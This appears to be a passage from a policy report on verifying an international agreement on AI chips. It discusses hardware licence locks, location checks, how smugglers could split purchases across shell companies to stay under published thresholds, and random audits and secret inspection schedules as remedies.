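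Hardware locks would make shipped chips easier to disable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests chips that stop working unless several parties keep approving their licences. Each of those parties could then shut the chips down by withholding approval, so an importing state might prefer a rule that kept them running unless a majority objected. The locks would also have to survive attack by a government that holds the chips, and O'Keefe cautioned that nobody yet knew how robust such mechanisms could be.

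Location checks are a milder option. They would show that a chip had left its declared site, but could not bring it back or reveal who was using it. IAPS thought they could enforce controls with existing technology, whereas Egan wanted more development and testing before manufacturers built them into commercial chips. A regime could first use them to supplement random inspections, and rely on them for promotion decisions only after inspectors had compared the results of both.

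### When thresholds guide evasion

When a limit is published, smugglers know how much they can buy without attracting attention. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) warned that buyers could make repeated purchases just below the diffusion rule's limit of 1,700 H100s. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that one company could set up several shell organisations to do the same. Thirty shells could have bought 51,000 H100s in a year, which is more than the national cap for three years, and none of those chips would have counted towards the cap. With a limit of 300, a smuggler would need 170 shells to buy the same quantity.

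Counting related purchases together is a better remedy than keeping the threshold secret, because honest buyers need to know when to apply for a licence and smugglers can learn a hidden limit by trial and error. The November 2026 rule does this for data centres that serve Chinese customers. As Morrison Foerster explains, its computing threshold covers facilities networked to work as a unified whole, so an operator cannot avoid it simply by dividing the chips between buildings.

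Random audits help even when inspectors do not know which buyers are related. If they audited 5 per cent of small orders, a smuggler who placed 30 would have a 79 per cent chance of facing at least one audit. The audit would still have to expose the shell company, which depends on how well officials can trace ownership.

Governments can game thresholds too, by preparing for the test and neglecting everything else. To limit this, a regime can publish the standard but keep the inspection sites, dates and sampled serial numbers secret until the inspectors arrive. Intelligence agencies may still find evidence of diversion in a country that has passed every test. The specification allows the council to refuse promotion on that ground, but the council has to show the evidence to the appeal panel, and some agencies would rather allow a promotion than share the evidence.
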